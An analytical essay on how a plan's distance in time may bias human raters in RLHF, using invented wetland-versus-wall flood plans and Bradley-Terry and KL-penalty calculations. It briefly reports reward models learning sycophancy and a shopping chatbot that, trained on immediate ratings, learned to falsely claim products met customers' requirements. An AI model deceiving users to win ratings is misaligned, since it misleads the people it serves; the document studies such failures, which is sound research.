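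The same data give only limited evidence of overconfidence. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so any forecast above 50% was at least 60%, and if well calibrated, no more than 40% of those forecasts would have failed. On nuclear weapons, 45% of the nonspecialists' forecasts above 50% failed (37 of 83), compared with 23% of the specialists' (15 of 66). On borders, the failure rates were 27% and 24%. Only the nonspecialists on nuclear weapons exceeded 40%, by about four forecasts. Stated probabilities were typically within about five percentage points of how often events happened, although this was easier because 65% of all answers were zero.

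A different mistake was more common. Risk accumulates over time, and if an event has the same independent probability f of happening each year, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If there is a 5% chance each year that the council abandons the wetland, the chance that it does so at some point is 23% over five years and 54% over fifteen. Most forecasters who saw a real risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people stay too close to their first estimate, and that they may replace the question about probability with a hunch about character, such as whether a government is aggressive. Such a hunch doesn't depend on the time period, so the answer is much the same for five years as for twenty-five. A rater would make the same mistake by asking whether the council seems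 competent instead of how likely it is to keep funding the project until year fifteen.

More discussion doesn't reliably fix long-range forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) to estimate threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. After four months of debate, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament, compares such long-range estimates to opinion polls. That comparison goes too far for the slow-moving topics that Tetlock studied, but if raters' forecasts of a plan's results are closer to opinions, the average rating will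 depend on whom the developer recruits.

Averaging many forecasts reduces random errors, and in Tetlock's data it improved accuracy most for 25-year forecasts. But averaging would not remove a shared tendency to adjust too little for a longer period.

### Why the wording matters more when raters can't forecast

Raters who can't predict what a plan will do may judge it by how thorough, confident and well organized it seems. This is reasonable up to a point, because careful planners tend to write careful plans.

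Suppose a rater has two independent estimates of the wetland's worth, one from their own forecast and one from their impression of the text. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by one divided by its squared typical error. If the forecast for next year is usually off by 1 point and the impression by 2, their weights are 1 and 0.25, so the impression gets 20% of the total weight. If the forecast for fifteen years ahead is usually off by 3 points, its weight falls to about 0.11 and the impression's share rises to 69%.

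If polished wording makes the plan seem 1 point better than it is, it adds 0.2 points to the rating of the next-year version and 0.7 points to the rating of the fifteen-year version. The effect is more than three times as large for the later date, even though the rater has acted reasonably.

The calculation assumes that the text is equally reliable at both dates. It probably isn't, because the agent that wrote the plan faces much the same uncertainty about year fifteen as the rater does. A rater who overlooks this will trust the text too much. That mistake is plausible, because Enke and Graeber found that people who were less sure of their own decisions about delayed rewards were more likely to follow expert advice, and an AI agent's plan often reads like expert advice.

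None of these studies varied a plan's date and measured how much its wording affected ratings, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the shoppers were satisfied with a chatbot's advice until they saw what they had bought, which shows that text can badly mislead people when they can't check the result.

### Telling the three effects apart

Changing what a rater sees affects abstraction, discounting and forecasting error differently. In the table, both flood plans begin to produce benefits in the same year, and "discounting" excludes doubt about whether those benefits will arrive.

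| What changes | Abstraction | Discounting | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates move from next year to year fifteen | The wetland gains and the wall loses | Both lose value, but the same plan wins | Ratings become less accurate and depend more on wording, so either plan could gain |
| The plans include more accurate detail | The effect shrinks if raters work through the detail | Little changes | Errors shrink if the detail helps predict the result, but may grow if it only makes a plan more persuasive |
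| Raters receive sound probabilities | Little changes, because the odds count for less at a distance | Nothing changes | Errors shrink |
| Raters see the outcome | The effect should shrink, because the forty consents are now concrete | Nothing changes if the outcome still lies fifteen years ahead | Errors disappear if the outcome is real, and otherwise depend on the quality of the simulation |

The best way to separate discounting from doubt is to give raters trustworthy probabilities. If raters who preferred earlier benefits then stop doing so, their preference came from their forecasts, as it seems to have for most people in the Social Security experiment. If they still prefer earlier benefits, they care about the delay itself. Adding detail is less informative because it could change both how abstractly raters think about outcomes and how they forecast them.

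The three effects can also occur together, and a rater's final choice doesn't reveal how much each of them contributed.

### When abstraction and discounting pull in opposite directions

Abstraction and discounting change the wetland's score in opposite directions when only its completion date is moved later. Suppose the wall would be ready next year and the wetland in fifteen years, and a rater would give each plan 6 points if both were ready next year. If distance raises the weight on the wetland's desirability from 50% to 60%, its score rises to 6.4. An exponential discount of 2% a year over the fourteen extra years then reduces that score to about 4.8, well below the wall's 6. The two effects cancel at a discount rate of only about 0.5% a year.

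The numbers are invented, but the experiments also suggest that discounting may be the stronger effect here. In Barnfield's oldest group, each year of delay between 10 and 30 years reduced a policy's chance of being chosen by about half a percentage point. At that rate, fourteen years of delay would lower the wetland's share by about 7 points, and an abstraction effect of 0.1 would raise it by about 4. If both figures applied to the same raters, the share would fall by only 3 points, and a developer could easily conclude that the date hardly mattered.

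The wall would also protect the town during the fourteen years before the wetland is ready, and a flood could come in any of them. A rater who counts those extra years of protection in the wall's favor isn't discounting, so an experiment meant to measure discounting has to give both plans the same number of years of benefit.

When the council postpones both projects by the same amount, the two effects no longer conflict. Abstraction favors the wetland. Hyperbolic discounting also favors it if it was due later than the wall, and leaves the ranking unchanged if both were due in the same year. Forecasting error has no fixed direction in any of these cases. It could favor the wetland if its plan describes birds and boardwalks confidently, or the wall if raters find a concrete wall more believable.

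## When a difference between near and distant judgments is an error

Suppose Ruth rates the next-year version of the flood plans and Daniel rates the fifteen-year version. Ruth picks the wall because getting forty consents looks like a lot of trouble. Daniel reads the same paragraph about the landowners but decides the extra protection is worth the trouble and picks the wetland.

According to premise 3, at least one of them has made a mistake, but their disagreement alone doesn't prove this. The later date might be a good reason to favor the wetland, in which case both could be right. The plans might also be equally good, so that either choice is acceptable. A consistent shift across hundreds of raters would show that the date had influenced them, but not whether it had made them more or less likely to choose the better plan.

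Collecting more choices wouldn't settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the product of two things that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function R, which represents what a person wants. The other is a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The behavior π is then:

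π = p(R)

Many different pairs of a planner p and a reward function R give the same policy π. Daniel may want ease and protection equally but give protection too much weight when the date is late. He may care more about protection in distant projects and reason perfectly. He may even want the town to flood but consistently choose plans that prevent it. All three descriptions fit the same choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one.

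We therefore can't call Daniel biased without assuming something about what he wants or ought to want. The algorithm in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) makes such an assumption when it infers people's preferences from their choices, because it treats hyperbolic discounting as a bias to correct for. The researchers compared its conclusions with those of impartial people who saw the same choices. This check is useful only if people broadly agree on what counts as a bias.

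### What the feedback should measure

A developer could want raters' choices to measure at least four things. In the invented history below, they don't all favor the same plan.

| Target of the feedback | What happens in the fifteen-year version | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's judgment now | The rater puts 60% of the weight on desirability | Wetland |
| The rater's considered judgment | After a day with the records of similar schemes, the rater puts 60% on feasibility | Wall |
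| The judgment of residents once the outcome arrives | In year twenty, most residents enjoy the wetland and have forgotten the negotiations | Wetland |
| The actual effect on welfare | The consents took three extra years, and a flood in year sixteen ruined homes that the wall would have saved, a loss greater than all the wetland's later benefits | Wall |

If feedback is meant to measure what raters think now, a distance effect can't be an error, because Ruth and Daniel both report their judgments accurately. But a developer who asks about flood plans usually wants to know more than what raters currently think. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people sometimes choose things that harm them, for example because they lack information or discount the future severely. People's choices alone therefore can't determine what an AI system ought to do.

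The same paper considers targeting what a person would want if rational and informed, which is close to considered judgment. This would remove many mistakes, but someone has to decide which corrections to make, and they can't decide that from observation alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people hold preferences at several levels of abstraction and over several time horizons, and that it is unclear which should take precedence. A rater who thinks for a day may choose the wetland if they focus on making the town safer, but the wall if they focus on landowners.

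Residents have a strong claim to judge the result because they live with it. Sidgwick (1907) held in *The Methods of Ethics* that only the person who has a feeling, at the time of having it, can directly judge how desirable it is. But he added that people can go wrong when they compare a present feeling with one they only imagine. Residents who have spent years beside the wetland can only imagine life behind a higher wall, so their special authority covers only life beside the wetland.

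The plan can also change what residents want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by every set of preferences that a person might come to have. They compared eight targets for such situations, and each either risked rewarding an AI system for undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. An agent trained to satisfy the residents of year twenty, for instance, might do better by advertising the wetland than by improving it. Training on people's initial preferences can also cause trouble. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns, and it may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would later have questioned them.

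For a flood plan, the effect on welfare is the most defensible target because it includes people who moved away after the flood and never got to judge the wetland. Flooded homes are easy to count, but welfare is hard to measure, and the economist Bernheim argues that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties. At the time of rating, considered judgment is the best substitute available to a developer.

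### Whether distance gives a clearer view

Daniel's supporters can argue that distance helps him focus on the project's purpose. Collecting the consents takes months, while the protection lasts for decades. People about to start a troublesome job are also tempted to choose an easier option. They feel less of that temptation when the job is years away, which may be why they support worthy policies more readily when the policies start later.

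The argument about temptation doesn't fit raters well, though, because they won't be collecting the signatures. The consents also aren't a distraction from the purpose, because without them the wetland protects nobody.

The main argument against Daniel is that he neglects whether the plan will work. If we treat the feasibility scores of 4 and 7 as 40% and 70% chances of completion, the wetland is worth 8 × 0.4, or 3.2 points, and the wall 5 × 0.7, or 3.5. The wall scores slightly higher, and the date doesn't affect the calculation. Adding weighted scores, by contrast, can make an impossible plan look good. If desirability gets 60% of the weight, a plan with a desirability of 10 and a feasibility of 0 scores 6, more than the wall's 5.8.

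*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a similar danger in training. A rater prefers the faster of two routes, assuming the trained agent will follow it perfectly. If the agent is less capable than that, the result can be catastrophic, and the rater should have chosen the slower route. The paper's human study found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their preferences, so telling raters what a town can realistically manage might change their choices too.

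Daniel can reply that feasibility covers effort as well as the chance of failure. Both versions state the same odds, and if he has already taken them into account, only the effort remains. Forty conversations of three hours each would take 120 hours of staff time, which is little work for decades of better protection. If Ruth has also allowed for the odds and still lets those hours decide the matter, her judgment is distorted. Who has made the mistake therefore depends on whether the consents represent a real risk that the landowners will refuse, which Daniel would be wrong to ignore, or just a modest amount of work, which Ruth would be wrong to treat as a major drawback.

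### Whether lateness is a reason to care less

Discounting a late benefit because it may never arrive is easy to defend. The dispute is about discounting it only because it is late, which economists call pure time preference.

Sidgwick rejected pure time preference within a single life, on the principle that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." The principle still allows someone to prefer a present good because it is more certain. Sidgwick also held that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view. Under these two principles, the fact that a flood would come in year fifteen is no reason for a rater to give less weight to keeping a resident's kitchen dry.

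The mathematician and economist Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. If Ramsey was right about the cause, this discounting resembles the failure that construal-level theory predicts. In both cases, a rater neglects what they can't picture, whether that is the difficulty posed by the forty landowners or the benefit to future residents.

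Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, examined six arguments for discounting at a fixed yearly rate and concluded that each one, if it justifies anything, justifies attention to something other than time:

- If distant predictions are less reliable, we should discount for improbability. Some distant predictions are quite safe, so a fixed yearly rate would get them wrong.
- Money that arrives early can earn a return, but people can't invest their enjoyment of a landscape. Parfit's example is countryside that an airport would destroy, and the same is true of a walk through the wetland.
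- If future people will be richer, an extra pound may benefit them less, but then their wealth is the reason and we should check whether they will in fact be richer.

Parfit also argued that if most citizens care less about the future, a democratic government may have a reason to follow them, but this doesn't show that they are right. The same applies to raters. Discounting appears in every country researchers have tested, but that doesn't show that it is justified.

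In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Arrow (1995) found the principle of treating all generations equally reasonable but thought it required too much sacrifice. Building on work by Tjalling Koopmans, he imagines an investment that only the first generation can make, in which each unit given up produces a small benefit every year forever. Without time preference, the endless benefits outweigh any finite loss, so the first generation should give up almost everything.

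Arrow then considered a more realistic case in which every generation can invest. Each should save a share 1/θ of its income, where θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1.5, each generation should save two-thirds of its income. Ramsey had similarly calculated that a family with £500 a year should save about £300, and admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concluded that some pure time preference is necessary and tentatively proposed about 1% a year.

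Parfit answered that we should limit sacrifice directly instead of pretending that later benefits matter less. If we could prevent either a small disaster soon or a large one later with the same sacrifice, a discount rate could lead us to prevent the small one. This reply is strong for raters, because when two plans require the same sacrifice from today's residents, worries about excessive sacrifice give a rater no reason to prefer the plan with earlier benefits.

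Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* offers a different defense, based on personal ties. People may care more about a spouse than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status, and they may likewise care more about their children than about distant descendants. Parfit had objected that such ties make no difference when the harm is grave. Mogensen replies that most of us would have much stronger reasons not to divert a runaway trolley toward one person if that person were our own child.

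Mogensen accepts that this defense has limits, because strangers can't matter less to us just because of when they live. Mogensen thinks these limits may not apply when humanity acts as a whole, as in climate policy, but a town's flood defenses are not such a case. The argument therefore offers little support to a rater with no ties to the town. It offers little to residents either, because after fifteen years most of the beneficiaries will be the same people and their children. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) makes a related argument against time preference, that because generations overlap, discounting also gives less weight to young people who are already alive. At 3% a year, a child born 25 years after a parent would count for about half as much as the parent.

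A rater who is impatient in private life need not be impatient on the town's behalf. Ramsey once told friends that the eventual death of the world had almost no present value, which seems to contradict his 1928 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) report the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was giving his friends a personal discount rate and using a public one in the paper.

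Over fifteen years, the two sides are closer than their philosophical dispute suggests. Mogensen reports that in debates over climate policy, the economist Nordhaus uses a pure discount rate of 1.5% a year, while Stern uses 0.1%, and only to allow for the risk of human extinction. Over the fourteen years between the two versions of the flood plans, those rates reduce a benefit's value by 19% and 1%. The hyperbolic rater in the earlier example reduced a benefit's value by more than half in five years. A developer can treat a discount that steep as an error without settling the dispute, provided that it doesn't reflect doubts about whether the benefit will arrive.

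### Tests that don't assume the answer

A useful test of error should be acceptable to people who disagree about the target of feedback or about time preference. The simplest test is to change only the date and see whether raters switch plans. If Daniel picks the wall in the next-year version, he should be able to name something relevant that the date changes. Time preference at a constant rate can't be the reason, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A varying rate can change the ranking, but Ramsey noticed that it can also lead people today to rank two future benefits differently from the people alive when the first one arrives.

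Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue more generally that genuine preferences should stay the same when a question is asked in equivalent ways. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from the data they studied, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. But consistent raters can still be wrong. As the paper notes, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check while rating the wrong thing. Similarly, raters who ignore the forty consents at both dates will give the same judgment each time.

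A switch also doesn't show which choice was wrong. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. By that rule, Daniel's two choices leave the wetland and the wall unranked. The rule is cautious, but it gives the developer no preference to train on.

A stricter test adds a plan that is worse in one respect and better in none, which economists call a dominated option. Plan C could be the same wetland with sixty consents instead of forty, which lowers its feasibility from 4 to 3. Choosing C over A is a mistake under any sensible target, so the test is good at catching careless reading. It is poor at catching a small distance effect, because more weight on desirability would rarely lead a rater to choose C. If w is the weight on desirability, A's lead over C is 1 − w, so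 A stays ahead unless the rater ignores feasibility completely. Suppose a one-point lead has the same effect on choices as a one-point reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. Moving w from 50% to 60% would then raise the share who choose C only from about 38% to 40%, and a developer would need over 6,000 raters for each date to detect the change reliably.

Developers could also look for predictable regret by asking raters to score a plan again as its date approaches. Regret over a failed plan doesn't show that the early score was wrong, because even a plan with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten. But if scores for wetland plans nearly always fall as construction approaches, and raters have learned nothing new, the early and late scores can't both be right. The late scores may be the wrong ones, since people can become too cautious at the last minute.

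Regret is even harder to interpret when people's values change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life. He has reason for regret whether or not he becomes a poet, so he can't use regret to decide. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that informed preferences are a workable target when people's preferences change because they learn more about what they want, but not when their values change. Developers would need to know which has happened, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that this requires understanding why the preferences changed.

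Forecasts provide the clearest evidence because they can eventually be checked against what happens. If raters give each of 100 wetland schemes a 70% chance of completion and towns complete only 50, the raters were too optimistic. If the schemes are independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 9 points. A larger gap for fifteen-year schemes than for next-year ones would show that forecasts get worse with distance, regardless of one's views on time preference.

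This test's results take fifteen years to arrive, and they exist only for the plans that towns attempt. Good forecasts also don't guarantee good choices, since Daniel could know the odds exactly and still give them too little weight. And raters could pass the test by predicting the average completion rate for every plan, which would be accurate overall but wouldn't help anyone choose between two plans.

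## How a distance effect would enter a reward model

Suppose a later date does push raters toward the wetland, and this is a mistake. The mistake does harm only if the reward model learns it (premise 4) and it then changes the plans the trained AI system writes (premise 5). The equations behind reinforcement learning from human feedback show what would happen to a mistake of a given size.

### A model of shifting weights

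Let a plan's reward be the same weighted sum as before, with a separate symbol for each weight:

r = w_D × desirability + w_F × feasibility

The weights depend on the date. In the next-year version, both are 0.5 and the plans tie. If a later date moves an amount x from w_F to w_D, the wetland's score rises by 4x points and the wall's falls by 2x, so the wetland leads by 6x.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two plans' rewards equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share who choose the first plan. If one point of score counts as one unit of reward, a shift of x in the weights changes the log-odds by 6x. Starting from an even split, where the log-odds are zero, moving a tenth of the weight changes them by 0.6, and 65% of raters then choose the wetland.

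### From effect sizes to choices

The large replications didn't measure x, but they did measure how much a later date changes the way people describe everyday actions. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that the difference a rater perceives between two plans varies along a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve and has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. An effect of d standard deviations therefore becomes:

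log-odds = d × π/√3

| Experiment on time | d | Log-odds | Weight moved (x) | Share choosing the wetland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.145 | 0.024 | 53.6% |
| Sánchez and colleagues | 0.276 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 62% |
| Liberman and Trope (1998) | 0.92 | 1.67 | 0.28 | 84% |

Applying these figures to a comparison of plans assumes that if distance changes how people describe locking a door on a questionnaire, it changes how they compare a wetland with a wall by the same number of standard deviations. With a more realistic link of 0.3 between abstraction and evaluation, the smallest effect would lead only about 51% of raters to choose the wetland. The effect could also be larger if the questionnaire doesn't measure the kind of abstraction that matters for comparing plans.

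The 84% in the last row is only of historical interest. The examples below use 53.6% because it is close to the 54% that the evidence on evaluations suggested.

### When the error cancels

A later date changes a plan's reward by x times the difference between its desirability and feasibility. Comparisons show only the difference between two plans' rewards, so this error cancels out when it is the same for both plans.

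Suppose raters compare the wetland (8 and 4) with a smaller wetland that scores 7 and 3. Desirability exceeds feasibility by four points in both plans, so a later date adds 4x to each, and the larger wetland leads by 1 point at every date. Two outputs from one AI system for the same request may often be similar in this way, and comparisons between them would contain almost no distance error. But these comparisons also contain no information about how to trade desirability against feasibility. The reward model has to learn that from comparisons between plans with different mixes, like the wetland and the wall, where the error doesn't cancel.

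The distance effect doesn't cancel between different dates either. If raters compare two copies of the wetland plan, one for next year and one for fifteen years from now, the later copy leads by 4x only because of its date. With x at 0.024, about 52% of raters would choose the later copy. For two copies of the wall plan, about 49% would.

When two plans have the same date, discounting shrinks the gap between them but leaves the better plan ahead. If one plan leads by 1 point, 73% of raters choose it. A discount of 2% a year over the fourteen extra years cuts the lead to 0.75 points and the share to 68%. The reward model would rank late plans correctly but understate the differences between them.

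### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

With 100 raters, the share who choose the wetland typically differs from the share in the full rater population by about 5 percentage points, so a developer couldn't tell 53.6% from 50%. With 10,000 raters, the typical error falls to half a point, and 53.6% is clearly above 50%. Adding raters reduces the random error but not the bias they share, so the reward model fits the biased share more precisely.

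*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model ranks options by their average value if the random part of people's judgments follows the same pattern for every option and a few mild conditions hold. A distance effect breaks the same-pattern condition because it favors some kinds of plan over others.

A bias can also survive when it affects only some of the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyze what would happen if stressful work changed raters' preferences. If a fraction f of ratings come from affected raters, whose chance of choosing one output rises by δ, the average chance rises by f × δ. In one of their invented examples, a fifth of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53% and the reward gap becomes 0.12, nearly as large as in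 the flood example.

They also consider raters whose ratings are correlated because they share working conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of the bias, but it makes a small bias much harder to measure.

### Whether the reward model would learn the pattern

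A reward model has to infer desirability and feasibility from the text alone and learn how raters weigh them at each date. The signal is so weak that reliably distinguishing 53.6% from 50% takes about 3,000 comparisons for each date, and few developers will collect that many for a single pair of flood plans.

Pooling evidence from many requests helps a reward model learn the effect of dates only if that effect is similar across requests. In the multilab study, a later date made abstract choices more common for five everyday actions and less common for five others. If dates also affect plans in opposite directions, much of the effect would cancel out in a reward model that treats all plans alike. The model would need enough data on each type of plan to learn the separate effects.

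There is evidence that reward models can learn a bias whose direction depends on the request. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to reward agreement. This can happen even when the data include users on both sides of an issue, because the bias favors whichever opinion the user holds. A distance effect would have the same form, with the bias depending on the date in the request. However, the analysis assumes unlimited data and a very flexible model, so it shows that a reward model can learn such a bias, but not that it is likely to learn a weak one.

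*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested existing reward models and found that they favored long, highly structured, jargon-filled, vague and flattering answers, and often disagreed with people's judgments. The preference for vagueness could matter for long-run plans, since a plan that names a goal and leaves out the forty consents might score well whatever its date. But the balance between a good result and an easy one is harder to detect in a text than length or jargon, and a change in that balance with the date is harder still. Premise 4 is therefore plausible if the distance effect is a broad pattern across many thousands of comparisons, but doubtful if it appears only in flood plans.

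### How training amplifies a small gap

The last step of training balances high rewards against the penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the language model. If training finds the ideal balance, the probability of each plan is:

π(plan) ∝ π_ref(plan) × exp(r/β)

Here π_ref is the probability that the earlier version writes the plan, and β is the strength of the penalty. The odds of the wetland plan against the wall plan are multiplied by exp(gap/β).

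Suppose the earlier version is equally likely to write either plan and the reward gap is 0.145. If β is 1, the trained model writes the wetland plan 53.6% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the gap counts ten times as much and the share rises to about 81%. If β is 0.05, the share reaches 95%, so a slight preference among raters can become the model's usual answer.

The result also depends on how often the earlier version wrote each plan. If it wrote the wetland plan only 10% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would raise this to 32%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the earlier version never produces one of two answers. Training then can't introduce that answer, however much raters like it.

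Training amplifies real differences in the same way, which limits the damage. The next table assumes that the wall is truly better by various amounts and that β is 0.1.

| True lead of the wall | Wetland's share without a distance effect | Wetland's share with a distance effect of 0.145 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.02% |

When the wall leads by a full point, the distance effect still multiplies the wetland's odds by more than four, but only from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 5,200. The effect changes which plan is more common only when the wall's true lead is below 0.145 points. The town then loses less than 0.145 points by getting the wrong plan, which is a strong reason to doubt that premise 5 holds for a bias this small.

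The losses could still add up, because every town that asks would get a push in the same direction. An agent can also write plans other than these two. Suppose it can trade one quality for the other as long as the two scores total 12 points. With equal weights, a grand scheme that scores 10 and 2 ties with a balanced plan that scores 6 and 6. The distance effect gives the grand scheme a lead of 8x, or 0.19, and training then produces it 87% of the time instead of 50%. If feasibility is the chance of completion, the grand scheme is worth 10 × 0.2, or 2.0 points, and the balanced plan 6 × 0.6, or 3.6. Adding the two scores hides this difference, so the plans tie until the distance effect favors the worse one.

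Training on heavily biased feedback can do serious harm. As Liang and colleagues trained their shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of its advice fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met a customer's requirements when they didn't. The gap between satisfaction and real value was far larger than any plausible distance effect.

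### Why comparisons can't separate a bias from a preference

A developer who knew the size of the bias could subtract it from the rewards, but the choices alone aren't enough to determine that size. If 53.6% of raters choose the wetland in the fifteen-year version, the raters may have moved 0.024 of their weight to desirability, or they may have kept equal weights and judged the wetland's feasibility to be 4.29 instead of 4. They may also have a sound reason to like the wetland slightly more.

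Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a general form of this problem. In simplified notation, the log-odds of a rater's choice are:

log-odds = b + a × G

G is the reward gap the rater would see after careful thought, a is the share of that gap reflected in the rater's judgment, and b is a bias unrelated to the gap. The table shows four ways to get log-odds of 0.145.

| What is happening | b | a | G |
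|---|---|---|---|
| The wetland is slightly better, and raters see this | 0 | 1 | 0.145 |
| The plans tie, and the late date adds a lean | 0.145 | 1 | 0 |
| The wetland is much better, but raters barely notice why | 0 | 0.1 | 1.45 |
| The wall is clearly better, but the late date hides this | 1.145 | 1 | −1 |

Xing proves that for any gap and any level of attention, some lean b will fit the choices exactly. Using a larger reward model or collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore can't show which row is true. Even when b is known to be zero, finding out which plan is better takes roughly 100 times as many ratings if attention a falls from 1 to 0.1.

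Some biases show up as inconsistencies in the comparisons. If rewards lie on a single scale, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) must add up to zero. Xing checked 15,001 votes between pairs of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers, and found that 4.2% of the pattern in the votes was circular, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance. But this test would not detect the flood model's distance effect, which adds a fixed amount to each plan's reward at a given date. These amounts cancel around every loop, so the biased rewards fit the data perfectly.

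Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank one plan above another that most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the wetland to the wall and 60% prefer it to doing nothing, while 88% prefer the wall to doing nothing because its benefit is easy to see. The wetland wins both of its comparisons, yet a reward model trained equally on all three pairs ranks the wall first. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that when the data don't fit a single scale, the reward model ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. That average is 60% for the wetland and 64% for the wall.

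Researchers have separated preferences from biases in simple settings by making assumptions about how the bias works. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe a person who eats at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A standard method infers that the person prefers donuts, but their algorithm, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, gave a 59% probability to a preference for the cafe. It could do this because its data included the person's routes. A person who sets out for the cafe but turns off when the donut shop is close looks tempted, and one who takes a long way around the shop seems to be avoiding temptation. A rater's single choice between two plans doesn't provide this kind of evidence. Collecting choices at several dates would provide something similar, but the developer would still have to decide which date's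 choices reflect what raters really want.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that without any assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, a system that acts on its best guess can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

### How much a wrong model of the rater matters

Developers will never have a perfect account of how raters decide, so it matters whether small errors in that account cause only small errors in the learned reward. Researchers disagree about how worrying such errors are. Most of their results concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers what people want from sequences of actions instead of from comparisons.

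The pessimistic results are about discounting. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, the reward it infers can be almost unrelated to the true one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount hyperbolically, their behavior generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best course of action, even if the algorithm models the discounting correctly. In the paper's example of hyperbolic discounting, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. With a discount of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10, or 1 point, so the person buys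 the membership. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15, or −1 point, so the person goes home.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found that a tiny bias can cause a huge error, but only when someone designs the bias to target exactly the actions in the data. They proved that, under milder conditions, the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Simulations with shortsighted agents were consistent with this result, as were data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game.

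In the flood example, doubling x doubles the error in the reward, as Hong and colleagues would predict. But their guarantee covers the reward, not what a system does after training on it. With β at 0.1, training turns a small error in the reward into a large change in behavior whenever two plans are close.

Knowing what kind of bias people have can greatly improve inferences about what they want. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that modeling a shortsighted person as rational but a little careless led to poor inferences, and that using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the irrationality itself. A developer who knew that a distant date makes people give more weight to desirability could correct for it, but the evidence doesn't yet establish even which way a distant date shifts judgments of plans.

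### What a reward model learns when dates are missing

A reward model usually gets the same request and outputs as the rater, so its input includes any date in them. The date may be missing if it appeared only in the rater's instructions, or if the request gave none and each rater assumed one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. One of their examples is a preference that changes with the month in which people give it.

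Suppose half of the comparisons concern next year, where raters split evenly, and half concern fifteen years ahead, where 53.6% choose the wetland. A reward model that isn't given the dates learns the average, 51.8%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.07.

| Share of wetland plans after training (β = 0.1) | Next-year requests | Fifteen-year requests |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model sees the dates | 50% | 81% |
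| The dates are missing | 67% | 67% |

If the reward model's input omits dates, its bias is weaker on distant plans but extends to near ones, where raters had none. If the later date was a good reason to favor the wetland, the model can't use that reason. Including the date limits the bias to the plans where raters showed it, but doesn't remove it.

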